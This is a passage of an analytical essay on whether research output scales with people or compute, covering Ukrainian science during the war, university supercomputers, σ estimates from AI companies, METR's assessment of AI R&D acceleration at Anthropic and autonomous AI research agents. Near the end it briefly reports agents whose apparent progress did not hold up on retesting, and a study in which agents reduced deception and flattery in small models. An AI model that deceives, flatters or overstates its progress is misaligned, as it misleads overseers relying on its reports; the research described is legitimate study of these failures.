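Ukraine lost both scientists and laboratories after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022. At least 22 of the country's top 100 universities had suffered physical damage, but their output fell no more than that of the others. The paper attributes most of the decline to the loss of people and the breakdown of international collaboration.

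That finding came early. Papers often appear a year or more after the experiments, so many of those published in 2022 reported work done while the laboratories were still standing. Emigration is also hard to measure. Only 5.4% of 535 leading scientists had published from a foreign institution, while a survey that Ganguli and Waldinger cite put emigration at about 19%.

Later data show a deeper fall. Kreslova, Puljak and Sapunar (2026), in *The Impact of the Russo-Ukrainian War on Ukrainian Scholarly Publishing*, counted 12,475 articles in 2021 and 10,649 in 2024, a drop of 14.6%. The drop was about 6% in Croatia, which they chose for comparison because its universities had developed along similar lines since 1991. They call their study descriptive rather than causal.

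If the loss of equipment were the main cause, output should have fallen most in fields that need a lot of equipment. The evidence is mixed. Kreslova and colleagues found the largest declines in the physical sciences, as expected, but also in the social sciences. Output in clinical and health research stayed close to its earlier level. But *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), which follows individual scholars up to 2023, reports lower output in fields that depend heavily on resources, above all medical research. The decline affected scholars who had left the country as well as those who had stayed. Bombed laboratories cannot easily explain the decline among those who left, though moving to a new institution might.

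In Ukraine, as in wartime Germany, the bombs mainly damaged buildings rather than scientific equipment. United Nations in Ukraine's *Analysis of war damage to the Ukrainian science sector and its consequences* puts the cost of restoring public research infrastructure at $1.26 billion, of which $46 million is for scientific equipment and the rest is for buildings. The war has also brought power cuts, military service and a collapse in joint work with Russian colleagues, any of which could lower output even if no scientists left and no equipment broke. Ukraine's experience supports the view that science depends heavily on people and their working conditions, but it doesn't provide a clean estimate of either input's effect.

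### Supercomputers at universities

The historical record on compute is shorter, and most of it concerns computers as scientific instruments. An obvious approach is to compare American universities that own supercomputers with those that don't.

*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) measured how efficiently university departments turned their resources into research. Departments with a supercomputer on campus did better in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history. There was no benefit in computer science, economics or English, and the results for biology were mixed. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments with access to a supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments had a 35% advantage.

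The result for history is odd, since few historians need a supercomputer. HPCwire lists evolutionary biology instead, which would make more sense. If the history result is right, it suggests that having a supercomputer is partly a sign that a university was already strong, since a university that can afford one can probably afford good historians too. But a general advantage of wealthy universities should also show up in economics and English, and it doesn't. I think the machines helped chemists and engineers, but by less than the raw gaps imply.

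An earlier study by Apon and other colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of supercomputers, because it compared universities with their own past. *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, from University of Arkansas News, reports that universities that invested in supercomputers went on to publish more articles and win more money from the National Science Foundation, a major US research funder. Both had fallen again after two years if the universities didn't keep up the investment.

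Comparing a university with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences between universities, such as wealth or reputation, but not the effect of other changes that happen around the time of the purchase. A university may buy a supercomputer just after hiring a group of computational scientists, who would have raised output anyway. The decline after two years is consistent with the machine raising output and then becoming obsolete, but the end of a large grant could cause the same decline. We can't tell from either study how much of the extra output the computers caused.

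### Where progress follows computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) looks at particular problems rather than at who owns the computers. It traces progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. According to MIT News, it estimates that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas.

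The returns diminish sharply, however. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same gain. Many forecasts assume a constant elasticity, which implies larger gains. Suppose performance starts at 1 and a tenfold increase in compute raises it to 2. With a constant elasticity, performance doubles with each further tenfold increase, so a thousandfold increase raises it to 8. If each tenfold increase only adds 1, a thousandfold increase raises it to 4, and the output elasticity falls from 0.43 to 0.11 over that range.

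As with Moore's law, whether progress looks steady or exponential depends largely on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Degrees of error in a temperature forecast have no such built-in conversion, and a farmer may care more about some degrees than others.

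In these cases, more compute almost certainly causes better performance. A chess program with more computing time examines more moves, and a weather model with more compute can divide the atmosphere into smaller cells. Anyone can check this by running the same program on a slower machine. The 49% to 94% range is less certain, because algorithms and data improved over the same decades as the hardware. People wrote those algorithms, but may have written some only because faster machines made them practical.

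Better performance is also narrower than discovery. A more accurate weather forecast is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily teach anyone something new about the atmosphere. All five areas have a clear measure of success and a method that can use more computation. Many fields have no equivalent to running a forecast on a finer grid, so these areas probably show the upper end of what compute can do as an instrument.

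### The academic compute gap

Many university scientists now want to use AI but have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), from Thompson's research group, reports that the use of AI models has grown almost exponentially for more than a decade in nearly all scientific fields. The group is more cautious about claims from the heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

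A university that spends the same amount on chips every year gets more compute each time, but a shrinking share of what is sold worldwide. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the university's annual purchases of compute grow about sevenfold in five years. If the compute sold worldwide keeps growing at its recent rate of 150% a year, it grows nearly a hundredfold over the same period, so the university's share of new compute would shrink by a factor of 13.

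How much this matters depends on what the university wants to do. The group found in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast, so a chemist who only needs to run last year's best model will soon be able to afford it. A computer scientist who wants to train a model as large as the current best won't be able to afford that soon.

The elasticities from computer vision allow a rough estimate of that computer scientist's disadvantage. With an elasticity of 0.15 to 0.18, a rival with 13 times the compute and an equally good team would achieve improvements about 50% to 60% larger. That disadvantage is substantial, but far smaller than the gap in compute. The estimate is an extrapolation, and the elasticities came from published models rather than from an experiment that gave some teams more chips than others.

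FutureTech's growth figures describe how many scientists use AI. They can't show whether AI made those scientists more productive, because productive groups may have adopted it first. Comparing universities with AI companies would have a similar problem, because the companies with the most chips have also hired many of the best researchers.

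## AI companies as a test case: staff, experiment compute and the pace of progress

Following AI companies over time avoids part of this problem. The largest have multiplied their compute many times within a few years while hiring quickly, so both inputs have changed far more than at any university. Chip rents, salaries and financial filings provide a partial public record of what they bought. Progress is also easier to measure than in chemistry or medicine, because testers can give every new model the same standard tests.

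Test scores are a flawed measure of research because a company can raise them either by discovering a better training method or by training a larger model with existing methods. Only the first is a discovery, so we have to allow for the growth of training compute before drawing conclusions about research.

### What the companies buy

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But OpenAI started from a higher base. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of its data centres that it has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic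 had significantly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that an amended version, filed a week later, puts expected spending in the coming years at more than $895 billion, a large majority of it for infrastructure. About $448 billion of commitments fall before the end of 2030.

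Only part of this money pays for research. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so a good deal of the new compute must be serving customers. (How the company allocates its compute is one of the things it proposes to make public in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.)

The data on staff are much poorer. The forecasts above used growth rates of about 60% a year for OpenAI and 2.4-fold for research staff at the leading companies. Headcounts from PitchBook, a database of private companies, do not separate researchers from people in operations. By any of these figures, compute spending has grown faster than staff. At 60% staff growth, OpenAI's compute spending per employee would nearly double every year.

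### Two estimates of σ from the same purchases

The value of σ determines whether a fixed stock of chips would hold back a huge AI workforce. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the research labour and compute that four companies bought: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assume that AI supplied no research labour before 2025, so they count only human labour.

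Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on how well compute can stand in for people. With the constant-elasticity form, this gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

where K is experiment compute and H is the number of staff. Plotting the left side against the logarithm of the price ratio should give a straight line with slope σ.

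The slope was 2.58, so when the price of compute halved relative to wages, compute per researcher rose about sixfold (2^2.58 ≈ 6). For every dollar of wages, the company then spent three times as much on compute as before. Buyers respond this way when compute is a good substitute for researchers, so on this estimate a shortage of compute would not hold back a large AI workforce for long.

But six times as much compute may not buy six times as many useful experiments. Researchers who want to improve a very large model need experiments at something near its scale, and the scale keeps rising. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

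E = x · K / T

Here T is training compute and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size of the real one is informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) · ln T

and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

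The answer can reverse if the company's training runs also became six times larger, matching the sixfold rise in compute per researcher. Each researcher can then run exactly as many near-frontier experiments as before. Each experiment uses six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much relative to wages. A buyer who doesn't cut back at all when the price triples presumably has no substitute, which means σ is zero. The company's purchases are the same in both calculations, but this one defines the research input as near-frontier experiments instead of compute.

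Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Adding training compute to the equation drastically changed the coefficient on prices. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right input, so it counts against the first version. The second version relies on worse data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which suggests the fraction could be far off.

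Assuming the wrong fraction does little harm if the true fraction was constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. If the true fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. Fixing K at a third of T keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the regression has to estimate how companies respond to the price of these experiments when the quantity they buy never changes. The second version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but that isn't very impressive because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

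The wage data are patchy too. DeepMind's financial statements cover 2014 to 2023, but OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled in the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using in each year. The resulting dataset has 27 observations from four companies, and most of the variation comes from one shared trend toward cheaper chips and larger training runs. I don't think we can determine from these data whether σ is above or below 1.

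The choice greatly affects forecasts. Whitfill and Wu calculate that with σ above 1, AI research could accelerate explosively on a fixed stock of chips if φ + λ exceeds 1, which some estimates allow. With σ below 1, such acceleration would require φ above 1, meaning each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case even a constant human staff would eventually produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. The value of x could change this. If AI systems become better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, the same chips will yield more near-frontier experiments.

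### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Whitfill and Wu's data end just before AI began to do a substantial share of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one company during the period that followed.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

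METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap: the data may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

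The estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the newest unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the pace on either side of it, but that the unreleased models rule out this reading. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

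METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. In the terms used here, this is still AI-assisted research, with a large labour uplift.

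Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which would separate the effect of discoveries from that of larger training runs, and details of the bottlenecks, which would show which input was scarce. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety. The 1.9 figure rests on published evidence, but the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement. METR had good access and a reputation to protect, so its judgement deserves some weight, though much less than a published calculation would.

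Whether faster progress is due to AI automation or to more compute matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses a threshold in the policy when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation rather than more compute is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks it already has. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

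### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but a company can also speed up its research by buying more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to do this, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after adjusting for experiment compute.

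The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is experiment compute. This is the Cobb-Douglas form. If K stays fixed, doubling the pace requires labour to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

But K would probably not stay fixed. Suppose AI triples the labour of Anthropic's researchers. They now have three times as many ideas to test on the same chips, so an additional chip is worth more to the company than it costs. With these exponents and a constant chip price, the company keeps adding chips until experiment compute has also tripled, when the last chip is worth only its price. Progress then triples, since 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. A company that responds this way can double its progress with twice the labour and twice the compute, whereas with compute fixed it would need 3.5 times the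 labour.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of such an increase and compute for 45%. If we split the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% and compute for 36%. This leaves 20% for other changes at Anthropic.

The calculation assumes that the marginal cost of compute is constant, so that the company pays as much for the thousandth extra chip as for the first. This is unlikely, because extra experiment compute has to come from new chips, training runs or paying customers, and a sensible company takes the cheapest source first. If the marginal cost instead rises by a factor m each time experiment compute doubles, compute's part of the combined effect drops from 0.45 to 0.45 / (1 + log₂ m), and the shares change as follows.

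| Marginal cost when experiment compute doubles | Labour uplift needed to double progress | Increase in experiment compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 44% | 36% |
| Rises 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 57% | 23% |
| Doubles | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 62% | 18% |
| Quadruples | 2.9 times | 1.3 times | 68% | 12% |
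| No more compute at any price | 3.5 times | none | 80% | 0% |

Tadepalli's headline result, that AI's share is below half, holds only if the marginal cost of compute rises by less than about 15% per doubling. The broader conclusion, that compute deserves a noticeable part of the credit, holds even if its cost rises steeply. Compute would deserve more credit if it and labour are complements. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, mentions an Anthropic researcher who told METR that only ideas and compute, and no longer code, held the work back. The remark is consistent with labour and compute being hard to substitute for each other.

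Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's costs did not rise very steeply. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses the company's building programme to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But having cash doesn't make chips arrive sooner. GPU rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and with revenue growing twelvefold in a year, Anthropic lost sales with every chip it moved from customers to experiments. A moderate rise in marginal cost seems most likely, which would put AI's share between 50% and 60%.

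The exponents are uncertain too. With constant marginal cost, labour's share of the combined effect equals its exponent, so labour would need an exponent of 0.8 to account for 80% of the effect. Besiroglu and colleagues' computer vision estimates imply a labour exponent of 0.56 to 0.71. By Barlark's account, Tadepalli thinks the true exponent is below 0.55, because companies should divide their spending in line with the exponents, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

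A more basic weakness is that nobody has shown that Anthropic's experiment compute sped up. Tadepalli infers it from what a rational company would do. To explain a change of pace, experiment compute must have grown faster after October 2025 than before. The fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's total compute spending doesn't show this, because it is an average since 2023. Perhaps Anthropic could not shift its chips quickly enough. On Greenblatt's exponents, though, labour would account for 80% of the combined effect only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment (on a logarithmic scale) after a full year. That would be odd for a company where allocating compute is one of the main management decisions.

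The two sides may also be answering different questions. Suppose that AI doubled Anthropic's research labour and that the company doubled its experiment compute in response, so that progress doubled. Without AI, the company would not have bought the extra chips, so in that sense AI caused the entire acceleration. But if experiment compute had stayed on its old path, AI would have raised progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. METR may have meant the first comparison, while Tadepalli's numbers are closer to the second.

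The second comparison is more useful for working out what output scales with. It implies that a labour uplift raises output much less when compute can't grow alongside it. Tadepalli concludes from this that the case for regulating R&D compute is stronger than one would infer from METR's 80% figure.

### How much faster the researchers became

Estimates of the labour uplift at Anthropic range from about 2 to 12, and much of the disagreement comes from the same assumption about compute.

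Cotra arrives at roughly 10 in three steps. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms alone have to provide the whole acceleration, so their pace must more than double. It has to triple if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, or increase to 2.5 times its earlier rate if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much AI contributed.

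The second step is to estimate how much labour this takes. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift must be the square of the increase in pace, or 4 to 9. The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After months of faster progress, researchers need a still larger uplift to keep up the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to around 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

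This uplift means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration however many people it hired.

With Greenblatt's exponents instead of equal weights, the second step gives 3.5 to 7.4. If experiment compute also rises in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli expects, the range falls to 2 to 3. The third step would still add something, but most of the gap between a threefold and a tenfold uplift comes from assuming that experiment compute did not speed up.

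Anthropic's staff seem to support the higher figure. Cotra mentions informal reports from them of a roughly 12-fold uplift from the latest internal models. But people are poor judges of this. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median answer was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the company was getting a fourfold uplift in the sense of everyone doing everything four times as fast.

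The amount of code researchers produce gives another way to estimate the uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before AI coding tools spread. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR that gives his own opinion, Kwa (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas form gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

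The uplift stays within 3% of 2.8 for σ between 0.5 and 2, so it hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If the two are strong complements, faster coding quickly makes thinking, reading and planning the bottleneck, and researchers spend less time on code. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive at σ = 0.5. The hours this frees for other work bring the uplift to 2.75. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

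The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to around 2. Researchers also use AI to build things they would not have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, which raises the estimate. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

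If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. If algorithms supply half to two-thirds of all progress, overall progress becomes only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. If experiment compute also rose 2.5 times, overall progress would be 1.75 to 2 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. So either Anthropic bought much more experiment compute, or the uplift grew well beyond 2.5 between the spring and October. Both may be true, especially since this calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

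The uplift does seem able to grow that fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey would be. But it was a pilot with a single task, and AI tends to help most with tasks like this one, which had a precise score and needed little judgement about what to study.

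Growth in compute would keep raising research input even if the labour uplift stopped growing. Kwa estimates that compute is growing threefold a year, which multiplies total research input by about 1.6 annually under Greenblatt's exponents. Kwa also considers a case where compute grows eightfold over two years and the labour uplift reaches 3.5. Compute would then contribute a factor of 2.5 and faster researchers a factor of 2, bringing research input to about five times today's pre-AI baseline.

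## Does running more AI research agents produce more discoveries?

At Anthropic, people still decide what to study and which results to trust. Other projects leave most of these decisions to AI agents. Because an agent's compute use is easy to log, these projects provide the most direct measurements so far of how much research output a given amount of compute produces.

### How an AI search for discoveries works

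Most of these projects run the same loop. An AI model proposes a change to a starting point, such as a program that trains a small neural network. The system tests and scores the change. It then shows the model the best results so far, with notes on what failed, and asks for another proposal. This continues until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan et al., 2025) describes a typical example, ASI-Arch. It searches for better language model designs in the "linear attention" family, which handle long texts with less computation than standard models. An AI model picks one of the ten best designs so far, looks at four others from the top 50, and writes code for a modified version. A second model rejects the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one. The system then trains a small network with the new design, fixes any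 bugs and writes an analysis for the next round. Training error, benchmark results and an AI judge's opinion each count for a third of a design's score.

Research agents need inference compute to think up changes and experiment compute to test them, and the tests usually cost more. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its set-up wasted some of them. If experiments are 80% of the cost, even free inference would cut the cost of a search by only a fifth.

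The amount of compute each test takes largely determines how many ideas a search can try. ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs in 20,000 GPU-hours, about 11 GPU-hours each. It could try this many because it first tested every design in a tiny network and moved only the promising ones to larger networks. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a search that also saves full-scale training for candidates that pass tests requiring less compute. A complete run takes tens of GPU-hours when the task is to predict how long people will watch a video, and thousands when it is to improve the training of language models. METR points out that some methods for training the largest models can't be verified until someone has spent millions of dollars on a training run. At $1 million per test, ASI-Arch's 1,773 tests would have cost nearly $1.8 billion.

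The test also has to be reliable, because a larger search produces more false discoveries along with more real ones. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is a real improvement, and that the test passes all of these but also 5% of the useless ones. A thousand proposals then yield 10 real discoveries and about 50 false ones, and ten times the compute yields 100 real and about 500 false. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports a larger experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, used a stricter test that passes a useless change about once in a thousand tries. With that test, the same thousand proposals would yield 10 real discoveries and about one false one, but each claim requires eight training runs instead of one.

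False discoveries of this kind occurred in METR's runs. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make steady progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final programs. *Long-running Claude*, Anthropic's guide to using its models for long scientific tasks, describes a dependable check, or "test oracle", as crucial for autonomous work.

### Discoveries per unit of compute

ASI-Arch found 106 new designs, roughly one for every 190 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues plotted the running total against the computing hours used and got a nearly straight line, which they call the first "scaling law for scientific discovery itself".

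A design counted as a discovery if it outperformed human-made ones when the system retested it in a larger network. Automatic tests and an AI judge assessed the designs. The 106 discoveries met a standard set by earlier human work, which did not rise as the search went on. They are described as state of the art, but they can't all be the best at once. All 106 came from repeatedly modifying one human design, DeltaNet.

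The line also covers only 20,000 GPU-hours, which OpenAI's chips get through in under a minute. Liu and colleagues saw no sign of the line flattening, but forecasts about AI-driven research involve many thousands of times more compute.

A later version of the paper attributes 49% of the ideas in the best designs to a library of human research and 45% to the system's own experiments, and classes only 7% as original. It also compares ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search program, giving each the same AI model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. So discoveries per GPU-hour depend heavily on how well people have built the search, and a slope measured for one system is a poor guide to the slope for another.

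*Kosmos* reports a similar straight line for data analysis in several sciences. It measures compute in cycles, each of which runs up to ten literature searches and analyses. After 5, 10 and 20 cycles, academic groups that had supplied the research problems counted the findings they considered valuable, and the count rose linearly. However, three points are too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve, and the judges were collaborators on the project.

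The same groups estimated how long the work would have taken them, and by this measure the returns clearly diminish. The estimate roughly doubled, to about six months, as the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20, which is an output elasticity of about 0.5. Some of the findings were probably wrong, too. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79% accurate. Only 58% were accurate among statements that interpreted or combined results, which come closest to being discoveries.

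Prime Intellect's 2026 experiment is larger and has a better measure of output. The company gave 18 AI models eight H200 chips per run and asked them to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needs 2,600. The agents had no internet access but knew that a better method existed. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting program and the best human entry.

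The table lists every entry that took at least three days to reach its best result. The last column is the output elasticity implied by the steps saved after one day and the steps saved by the end.

| Model | Steps saved after 24 hours | Steps saved in total | Days | Output elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3, standard software | 155 | 316 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
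| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50 | 58 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's software | 165 | 360 | 3.6 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 190 | 232 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 | 0.82 |

All the elasticities are below 1, and most are below 0.5. They may be too high, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the best one, and only if it looked promising. Steps become harder to remove as a program improves, so later savings may represent more impressive work than earlier ones. Even so, a better model helped more than a longer run. In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 saved five times as many steps as GPT-5.5, while running Fable 5 for 8.7 times as long only doubled its savings.

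These figures are for one agent running longer. Adding agents could work less well, because they tend to have the same ideas and separate runs would duplicate much of each other's work. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same improvements and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI researchers. Up to eight can run experiments at once, but they have to propose ideas one at a time so that they don't waste experiments repeating each other. Adding more agents can't speed up that proposal step.

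METR's speedrun experiment measured compute and labour in dollars to compare agents with people. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to cut training time by 1%. The agents gave better value at first, but their progress slowed sooner. METR calls the budget at which people start to give better value the "expenditure horizon", and it was between $0 and $3,000 for the models tested. At $3,000, the agent and the person would each have achieved a speed-up of only about 1.2%.

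Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, and a second agent of the same height finds little left. A more capable model can reach higher branches. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 saved twice as many steps as Opus 4.8, which did well in METR's experiment, so the horizon has probably risen since then.

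### Counts and value

ASI-Arch's count rose in proportion to compute, while the number of steps saved in the speedrun rose much more slowly. The same search can produce both patterns. Suppose each design is an independent attempt, design quality follows a bell curve, and 6% of designs beat the human baseline, which is ASI-Arch's rate. We then get the following.

| Designs tried | Designs that beat the baseline | Best design, in standard deviations above the average |
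|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 3.9 |

The count rises tenfold each time, but the best design improves by less each time. Someone who wants to build a language model cares about the best design, because a model uses only one. A real search should do better than this, since it builds on its best results.

The effect of running more agents also depends on how much discoveries vary in value. If a discovery twice as valuable is four times as rare, ten times as many attempts make the best discovery about 3.2 times as valuable. In such fields, a few discoveries account for much of the total value, so a count that weights them all equally is nearly meaningless.

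For example, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists Muon, a human-invented method for adjusting a network during training, which alone cut the speedrun's training time by 21%. According to METR, Muon has since become widely used outside the speedrun. It would still count as one discovery, the same as a tweak that saves 1%.

### Large runs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. The agents improved the models on all ten, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen.

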